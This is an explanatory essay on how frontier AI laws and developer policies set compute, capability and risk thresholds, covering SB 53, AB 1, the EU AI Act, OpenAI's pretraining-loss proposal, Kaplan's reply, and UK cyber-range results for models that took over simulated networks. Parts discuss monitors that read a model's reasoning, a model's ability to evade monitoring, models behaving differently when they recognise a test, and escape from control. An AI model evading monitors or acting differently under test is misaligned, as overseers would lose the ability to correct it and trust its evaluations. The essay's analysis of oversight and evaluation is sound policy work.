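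Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The faster growth began in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning at the leading developers. The timing alone doesn't prove that these caused the faster growth, but it fits what developers say about their methods.

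The other change is that people can improve a model's results by using more compute when they run it. Suppose a model succeeds at a hard hacking task in 10% of attempts. If 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and a hacker can easily tell which one worked. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would use about 1.6 × 10^18 operations for all 20 attempts, compared with 7.2 × 10^25 for its training.

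Repetition doesn't always help this much. If the model lacks the knowledge it needs, every attempt may fail for the same reason. In biology, checking whether an answer is right may also take weeks of laboratory work.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds none that regulates the compute used to run a model. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a system using a lot of run-time compute might need only 10^24 training operations to gain an ability that would otherwise need 10^26. A rule for run-time compute would be hard to write because customers decide how much to use, often long after the developer has released the model.

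Thresholds can also miss fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to Ansari's earlier paper on hardware. A company can therefore add a dangerous capability to somebody else's model without coming near any threshold.

Compute still has some use despite these changes. *Beyond Training* still recommends it as a first screen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading developers, keeps it as one possible trigger for audits. It also cites pretraining compute as an example of how a stand-in measure can go wrong, and recommends that any threshold written into law be easy to change.

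### How many models cross each line

Some efficient models fall below the thresholds, but cheaper chips and larger budgets push others above them. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. They give each range about a 90% chance of containing the true number. They also expect the number of new models crossing each threshold to grow every year.

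Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It warns that its projections will probably be too low once a threshold falls far behind the frontier, because nobody documents all the less advanced models. A regulator would then have to handle many models or raise the threshold.

These forecasts are difficult to check. Epoch AI separately counted more than 30 known models above 10^25 by June 2025, which is consistent with more than 100 by 2028. Sources disagree about whether any model has reached 10^26. Brookings wrote after SB 53 passed that no model had reached that threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The second claim can't be right, because GPT-4 was within about a factor of five of the threshold in 2023. By contrast, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, puts the leading models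 at around 10^27.

Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outside counts of models above 10^26 have been too high, at least for Anthropic. It should matter less for counts of models above 10^25, since a model can be well below the American threshold and still comfortably exceed the European one. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which is a better basis for counting than outside estimates because providers have to notify the Commission.

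Even if many models cross a threshold, the number of companies covered may be small, because one developer may release several models a year and California's heaviest duties also depend on revenue. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53.

### What else could trigger the duties

Legislators can combine a compute threshold with other conditions, such as revenue, or replace it with them. A revenue threshold is easy to check against a company's accounts and spares small businesses costs they can't afford. An early version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $100 million, and the legislature raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to the California State Assembly. However, a revenue threshold misses well-funded start-ups with few customers.

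A threshold based on research spending covers such a company earlier. AB 1, the California bill that would strengthen SB 53, sets the threshold at $100 million a year. SB 27's condition is $1 billion, and Lifland and colleagues explain that this includes staff pay as well as compute. An official can check a company's total spending fairly easily, but the company has some freedom to decide how much of it counts as AI research.

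The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists further measures of a company's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 staff working on AI. It combines these with a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do.

A relative threshold covers models whose training compute is close to the largest used so far, for example within a factor of ten. Kumar and Manning estimate that this would cover 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. However, developers would need to know their rivals' compute to work out whether the law applied to them, unless a regulator collected the figures and published the threshold. A purely relative rule would also stop covering a model dangerous enough to need safeguards once larger models appeared, even though the model would be no less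 dangerous.

A law could also cover models based on the capabilities they show in tests, or let a regulator designate particular models. The table describes three hypothetical developers in a year when the largest training run so far has used 10^27 operations.

| | Start-up | Retailer | Biology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^23, added to an open-weight model |
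| Yearly revenue | $40 million | $20 billion | $1 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $700 million | $400 million | $8 million |
| Its model | One of the three most capable in the world | A shopping assistant two years behind the frontier | Gives expert help with dangerous pathogens |
| Should strict duties apply? | Yes | No | Yes |

The next table applies each trigger separately.

| Trigger | Start-up | Retailer | Biology company |
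|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Missed | Wrongly caught | Missed |
| More than 10^25 operations | Caught | Wrongly caught | Missed |
| Revenue above $500 million | Missed | Wrongly caught | Missed |
| Research spending above $100 million | Caught | Wrongly caught | Missed |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Missed | Rightly left out | Missed |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | Missed | Wrongly caught | Missed |
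| Tested capability | Caught | Rightly left out | Caught, if someone tests the model |
| Designation by a regulator | Caught, if the regulator knows enough | Rightly left out | Caught, if the regulator knows enough |

SB 53 combines the 10^26 threshold with a revenue test, so only the retailer among the three would count as a large frontier developer. AB 1 has a lower threshold and a spending test, so it would cover both the start-up and the retailer. SB 27 would cover none of the three, which is a smaller fault than it seems because the bill is meant to slow research at the very largest developers.

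These examples are deliberately hard cases. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have high revenue, spend heavily on research and train very large models, so most of the triggers would cover them. The choice of trigger matters mainly for newcomers, companies with unusually efficient methods, and companies that adapt other people's models.

Tested capability does best in the table because I assumed good tests. In practice, using it as the trigger is circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires its developer to test it. The law could instead use something easier to measure, such as compute or spending, to determine who must run the tests, and then use the results to determine which safeguards the developer needs. This approach would still leave out the biology company, unless the law kept a low threshold for biological data like the one in the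 2023 order.

Designation also depends on what the European Commission knows about a model. Before designating a model below 10^25, the Commission considers factors such as its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. It can do this for a well-known model, but it is much less likely to hear about an adapted model that a small company uses privately.

### Should the American threshold fall to 10^25?

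When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called the bill's 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. By October 2026, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would also lower California's threshold to 10^25.

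If models that advance the frontier can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a law with that threshold does not reliably cover the frontier. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more of these models. It would also match the European threshold, so a developer could use the same estimate for both.

On 17 October, Sacks wrote that some of the federal bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued the threshold is about one-hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, and that compliance costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller competitors.

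Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken the first part of that argument. Most of this year's Claude models used more compute than the 10^25 threshold, but less than ten times as much. Sacks may still be right about the largest models, whose compute Anthropic has not disclosed.

He has a stronger point about the future. More than 100 models are likely to exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and the compute for one costs perhaps $14 million at today's prices. A law that relied on this threshold alone would therefore reach many companies that are far from the frontier. Anthropic would also benefit if smaller rivals had to bear costs that it can easily afford, although it would be bound by the same rules.

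A spending condition deals with much of this objection. A start-up that spends $20 million on training one model would exceed 10^25 operations but stay far below $100 million in yearly research spending. The spending cutoff then matters more than the compute threshold. A cutoff of $100 million would cover many well-funded start-ups, while $1 billion would cover only a few very large developers. Legislators could also give smaller companies lighter duties, as SB 53 already does, so that those crossing the compute threshold would publish a basic report instead of hiring auditors.

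A lower threshold would also make avoidance harder. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will stop training just short of a threshold to escape regulation. A company may give up little by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 if an efficient model trained with that much compute can compete with the best. It would give up much more today by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24, though this would become easier within a year or two if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

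### How officials can change a threshold without a new statute

The EU has the most direct procedure. The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold through a type of legal measure called a delegated act, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. The Commission can also add other indicators.

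California considered similar powers but did not adopt them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with a board approving each change, according to the California Legislature's text. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust its definitions. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's (2025) analysis of the bill.

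The California Department of Technology writes that report. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the department reviews the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year. It recommends changes to the legislature but can't change the definitions itself. The first review is due by 1 January 2027.

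If the legislature acted on that first review in 2027, a new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. At the sixfold rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train when the department reports would need about 1.7 × 10^25 by the time the law changed. An agency could act sooner, but it would need clear instructions about the threshold's purpose, because the same evidence on efficiency could justify lowering it to cover dangerous models trained with less compute or raising it to exempt ordinary ones.

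The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agrees that numbers are especially likely to become obsolete, but doesn't think this is a reason to avoid them. Governments set cutoffs on continuous scales in every other area of policy. A legislature could reduce the problem by including both a number and a way to change it in the statute. The proposed California ballot initiative does this in a single clause, setting the threshold at 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

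## How are capability thresholds set?

A compute threshold determines which developers must test their models, but so far developers have mostly decided for themselves which test results call for stronger safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI-testing non-profit METR, lists twelve companies with published policies. Capability thresholds are the first common element it identifies.

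### From a harm to a threshold

A developer first chooses a harm to prevent, such as a biological attack, and works out how it could happen, including who might attempt it, what they already know and what they would have to do. It then looks for the step where a model would help most, describes the ability a model would need to give that help, and chooses safeguards for any model that has that ability.

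Suppose a small group with basic scientific training must complete three steps. The chances below are invented and assume that success at one step doesn't affect the others.

| Step | Chance of success without a model | Overall chance if a model made this step certain |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the materials | 50% | 2% |
| Producing a working weapon | 5% | 20% |
| Releasing it effectively | 40% | 2.5% |

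Without a model, the group has a 1% chance of getting through all three steps (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4). Perfect help with the materials would raise that to 2%, while perfect help with production would raise it to 20%. The threshold should therefore describe help with production, and the safeguards should block that help. This requires filters for ordinary customers and strong security against theft of the weights.

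Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons because different groups face different obstacles. The lower one concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known kind of weapon. The higher one concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that wants to design a new weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19. Such a team already has laboratory skills, but it would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can take that specialist's place.

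### The current thresholds compared

The table lists the main thresholds of three developers. Anthropic's come from its July 2026 policy, OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's follow its September 2025 wording. OpenAI's two levels are "High", meaning enough capability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", meaning enough to open new ones.

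| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
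| Cyberattack | None among the four thresholds that open its table | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost, or speeds up AI progress substantially |

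For biological weapons, a developer can measure whether novices do better at harmless laboratory tasks when they have the model. It then has to judge whether the improvement is "significant" or "meaningful", and whether success in a supervised laboratory would carry over to a secret attempt. Anthropic's higher threshold requires even more judgement because nobody can run a trial in which a team designs a weapon worse than COVID-19. The company has to rely on expert opinion and on tests of separate parts of the work.

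Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what was available from the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a developer instead compared each model with its predecessor, three models in a row could each raise an attacker's chance of success by 15%. That might look tolerable each time, but together they would raise it by 52%.

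Cyberattack capability is easier to measure, because testers can give a model real software and count the flaws it exploits. OpenAI's threshold still doesn't specify how many systems are "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. In August 2026, the company dealt with this by requiring precautions unless it could show that a model was below the threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read its written reasoning and alert a security team to dangerous actions.

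This is a sensible way to apply a vague threshold, since a false alarm wastes some time and money, while a missed danger could be much worse. But outsiders could not have known in advance what the threshold would trigger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the April 2025 version did not specify the response to Critical capability.

Each of the three companies decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies "if we determine" that a model meets it. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal advisory group. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update,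 finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A risk threshold is an accepted chance of a given harm. Unlike a capability threshold, it accounts for who might misuse the model, how often they would try and how well the safeguards work.

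Suppose the groups in the first example make one serious attempt every ten years. With a 1% chance of success each time, the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1%. If an attack would cause $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

A regulator might decide that no model may add more than $20 million a year to this expected damage. A model would cross the limit by raising the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.12%, an increase of one fifth. In the three-step example, raising the success rate for production from 5% to 6% would be enough.

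Detecting so small a change would take an impractically large trial, with about 8,000 people in each group on the assumptions behind the earlier trial of novices. The regulator would need something easier to observe, such as whether the model can reliably correct the mistakes that novices make during production. A risk threshold can help explain why a capability threshold is set where it is, even if nobody can test for the risk directly.

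The two kinds of threshold can also give different results for the same model. Suppose a model without safeguards would double the chance of an attack, adding $100 million a year in risk. It has clearly reached a dangerous capability. If filters and identity checks prevented 90% of the added risk, the model would add only $10 million a year and meet the limit. If someone then stole the weights, the added risk could return to $100 million.

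The arithmetic is simple, but nobody can yet estimate most of the inputs well. Biological attacks are so rare that past cases offer little guidance on how often people would try or how often they would succeed. Researchers don't know how much a laboratory result changes an attacker's real chances. Developers can test their safeguards only against the tricks their testers think of.

These uncertainties multiply. If serious attempts happen between once in 3 years and once in 30, and each has a 0.3% to 3% chance of success, the yearly chance of a successful attack is between 0.01% and 1%, and the expected harm is between $10 million and $1 billion a year. At the top of that range, a model would reach the $20 million limit with a 2% relative increase in the chance of a successful attack, while at the bottom it would have to triple that chance.

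Google DeepMind's biological and cyber thresholds refer to added expected harm. This brings them closer to what the public cares about than the other companies' thresholds, but Google DeepMind can't apply them without making assumptions about attackers and damage. The company could publish those assumptions to make the thresholds easier to check.

A limit for each model also doesn't limit the total expected harm from all models. In the example, ten models that each add $20 million would triple the expected harm, if their effects add up. Only a regulator that looks at the whole industry could set a limit on the total.

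### European risk tiers and California's AB 1

The EU's code of practice combines the two approaches. For each of the four risks the code names, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The signatory may add estimates of risk or of how a model tends to behave.

For biological weapons, a company might put a model in its first tier if it gives no more help than a textbook, in its second if it can guide a science graduate through production, and in its third if it can replace a leading specialist. The company must then write acceptance criteria, which explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It could accept the first tier without special safeguards, the second with strong filters and security, and the third only once the company has better protections. If the risk isn't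 acceptable, the company must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

The code doesn't set a numerical limit on risk, so two companies could accept different amounts of risk and both comply, as long as they explained why. Signatories must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached, which gives officials some warning.

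California's SB 53 lets each developer set its own capability thresholds. AB 1 has its own provisions on "dangerous capability" and on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the research behind more capable AI systems. Mowshowitz says the bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. California developers now have to plan for automated research as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to a listed harm, such as a model escaping control. A statutory definition would give all developers the same starting point, but without a test or a number, they would still decide for themselves whether a model met it. Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 but expects its drafters to correct some technical problems.

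### Why thresholds need a margin

A developer that waits until a model reaches a threshold will often be too late. Models improve between one round of tests and the next, and safeguards take time to build. Tests can also understate what a model can do. A developer therefore needs to act at some distance below the threshold:

margin = rate of improvement × (time between tests + time to prepare safeguards) + allowance for test error

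Suppose the threshold is a score of 60% on a hacking test, and new models' scores rise by 2 points a month. The developer tests every three months, needs two months to prepare its safeguards, and thinks its tests could understate a model's ability by 5 points. It should start preparing when a model scores 45%. If scores rise by 6 points a month instead, the developer should start at 25%.

The European code requires a safety margin to account for the possibility that the model later improves, the tests are weak or the safeguards fail. Companies have usually been less exact. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability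 Levels in some domains.

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests how thin a margin can become. The company had rated its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyber capability. After only a few days of testing Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical, and by then some internal work with the model did not meet the security requirements triggered by that conclusion.

### When does AI research become self-improving?

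Margins are especially important for automated AI research, because a model that speeds up research also shortens the time left to prepare for the next one. But developers don't use the term "recursive self-improvement" consistently. OpenAI reported "early signs" of it in a June 2026 policy document, quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and described it as AI development "itself accelerated by AI". Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently drive successive generations of more capable AI, "is not happening today".

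Both statements can be true, but the legal effect of a rule would depend greatly on which definition it used. A rule based on the broad definition would already cover companies whose models write much of their code, while one based on the narrow definition might not apply until people had largely left the process.

Anthropic's threshold falls between these. A model crosses it if it can replace the company's entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more compute normally give the equivalent of 9 times as much training compute each year, so a doubled pace would give two years' progress in one, or 81 times.

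Measures of how much work AI does can't show whether this has happened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. That is a lot of additional work, but research may still have to wait for chips, for experiments to finish or for someone to choose a good question. Anthropic's policy also states that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

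The cause of an acceleration is harder to establish than its size. The 90% acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 would nearly have met a test that required only a doubling, yet few people would attribute it to AI systems doing the research. Anthropic's condition about causes is therefore reasonable, but it also lets the company explain away a real warning. The policy partly makes up for this by counting a doubling that the company expects, as well as one it has observed.

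OpenAI sets a higher threshold for speed, at fivefold acceleration for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this would let about three years of progress build up before the threshold applied. For instance, seven months at that pace would produce 35 months' worth of progress. The critique also says that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or "several months", and that no outside evaluator tested this category for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's other criterion, a superhuman research agent, could apply sooner, but it is no easier to measure.

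The critique proposes a single numerical threshold instead. Developers would halt when an independent body found that a model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be much clearer than OpenAI's wording, but testers would have to build and grade a large set of two-month tasks. It could also miss a model that greatly speeds up research by doing thousands of shorter tasks.

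### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that doesn't depend on such tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and other later training. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of these results:

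loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same measure on another scale. OpenAI measures both on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47% between those two points.

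Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

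A loss limit would avoid a major weakness of compute thresholds. If a better algorithm produces a stronger base model with the same compute, the loss falls, so a loss limit would catch some of the efficient models that the 10^26 threshold misses. A developer can also measure loss before the later stages of training.

A limit on pretraining loss might allow little time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*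 (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

Companies can't yet compare their loss figures, because they test on different code and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second company's model seems to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create a shared test set fairly easily.

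### Kaplan's objections and counter-proposal

Kaplan's disclosure about training compute came in a reply to Pachocki that also included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it to set a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, companies can change the measured loss by changing their training or the format of the test, and a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

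Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models support the first objection. The last column uses Anthropic's internal capability index, on which higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in score, at 130, 133 and 140, despite having almost the same loss. Pachocki also lists advances outside pretraining as a challenge for the proposal, and his phrase "other measurements" allows for ways to address it.

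*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. The model with the lowest perplexity therefore isn't always the most accurate. This matters more when comparing two similar models than when roughly measuring general progress.

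Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter "Z" assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one. The model would never cross the limit, even if it were extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could find subtler ones, or train the model on material that worsens its score in a way that is hard to undo. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

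A limit would also leave companies free to keep improving their algorithms. If they couldn't use the improvements in large pretraining runs, they could save them up, and a company that later broke the limit might catch up very quickly. Thieves could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. They think a loss limit would help even without that restriction, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance, because the time gained could outweigh the later jump. Pachocki's essay doesn't specify who would judge compliance.

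Kaplan proposes several measures instead of one: a model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent. A model's ability to evade monitoring, for example, directly affects whether people can keep control of it, while a loss of 0.70 matters only because of the abilities that may come with it. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

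These measures are also harder to turn into a rule. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and companies disagree about how to measure the acceleration of research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) recommends giving AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Loss could still serve as an early warning alongside these measures, and a low loss could prompt closer tests before reinforcement learning begins. Developers would also need a separate limit on what the finished model can do, since o3 became far more capable than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

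## What can evaluations establish about a model?

A capability threshold has no effect unless somebody can tell when a model has reached it. Evaluations are better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't. A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks like that one. If a model fails to break in, the testers learn much less, because it might have succeeded with more time, better tools or a few more attempts.

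### The main kinds of test

The cheapest evaluations are sets of questions with known answers. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points. But exams mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, and someone who can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may be unable to carry it out. Scores also depend on how many tokens the model may use. In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 5 million tokens improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%.

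In an agent task, a model works alone with software tools, sometimes for hours, until it reaches a goal or runs out of budget. FrontierCyber, a set of such tasks from the testing company Irregular, tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved an Elite challenge. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a model will find a challenge. On a separate set of 22 narrower tasks, Astra solved 20 at least once.

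A fixed set of tasks can also become too easy. The AI Security Institute has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert level. Only six of the institute's tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving all six every time, so the set could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability.

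Cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, test whether a model can combine many skills in one attack. The AI Security Institute's first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

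To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have a model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly gave about half of them AI models and internet access, and the rest only internet access. Four people with models completed the main sequence (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

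A trial like this comes closest to answering the question regulators care about. But this one can't rule out a moderate benefit from the models it tested, and it provides little reassurance about models released a year later.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the network, unlike The Last Ones, had no planted way in.

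Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems. The institute gave the models no guidance beyond the goal, which was to take administrative control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The defences included separate corporate, management and research areas, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines.

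| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A perfect record is fairly informative even with only 12 runs, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

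Both Astra models went beyond known attack techniques. They formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges, and it concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cyber capability.

The conditions limit what the results show about attacks on real companies.

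| Condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Ordinary customers would find it harder to use the models this way |
| No security team watched the network or responded | The test can't show whether the models would avoid detection |
| A router mistake let the models reach internal systems directly | They started with more access than the institute intended |
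| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | A fully protected network might have been harder to attack |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | The models had fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| The models had no internet access or human help | With either, they might have done better |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes the institute as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' general ability, since neither had an especially large budget or a skilled human partner. It is less convincing for their performance against Zero Energy as designed, because the router mistake and the missing protections may have made their task easier. The institute plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version of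 the evaluation.

### How quickly a reassuring result expired

In April, the institute wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Its test results could have seemed reassuring, because the model, then the best available, failed in 7 of 10 attempts on a small, weakly defended network. It also failed to complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking an industrial control system.

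| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
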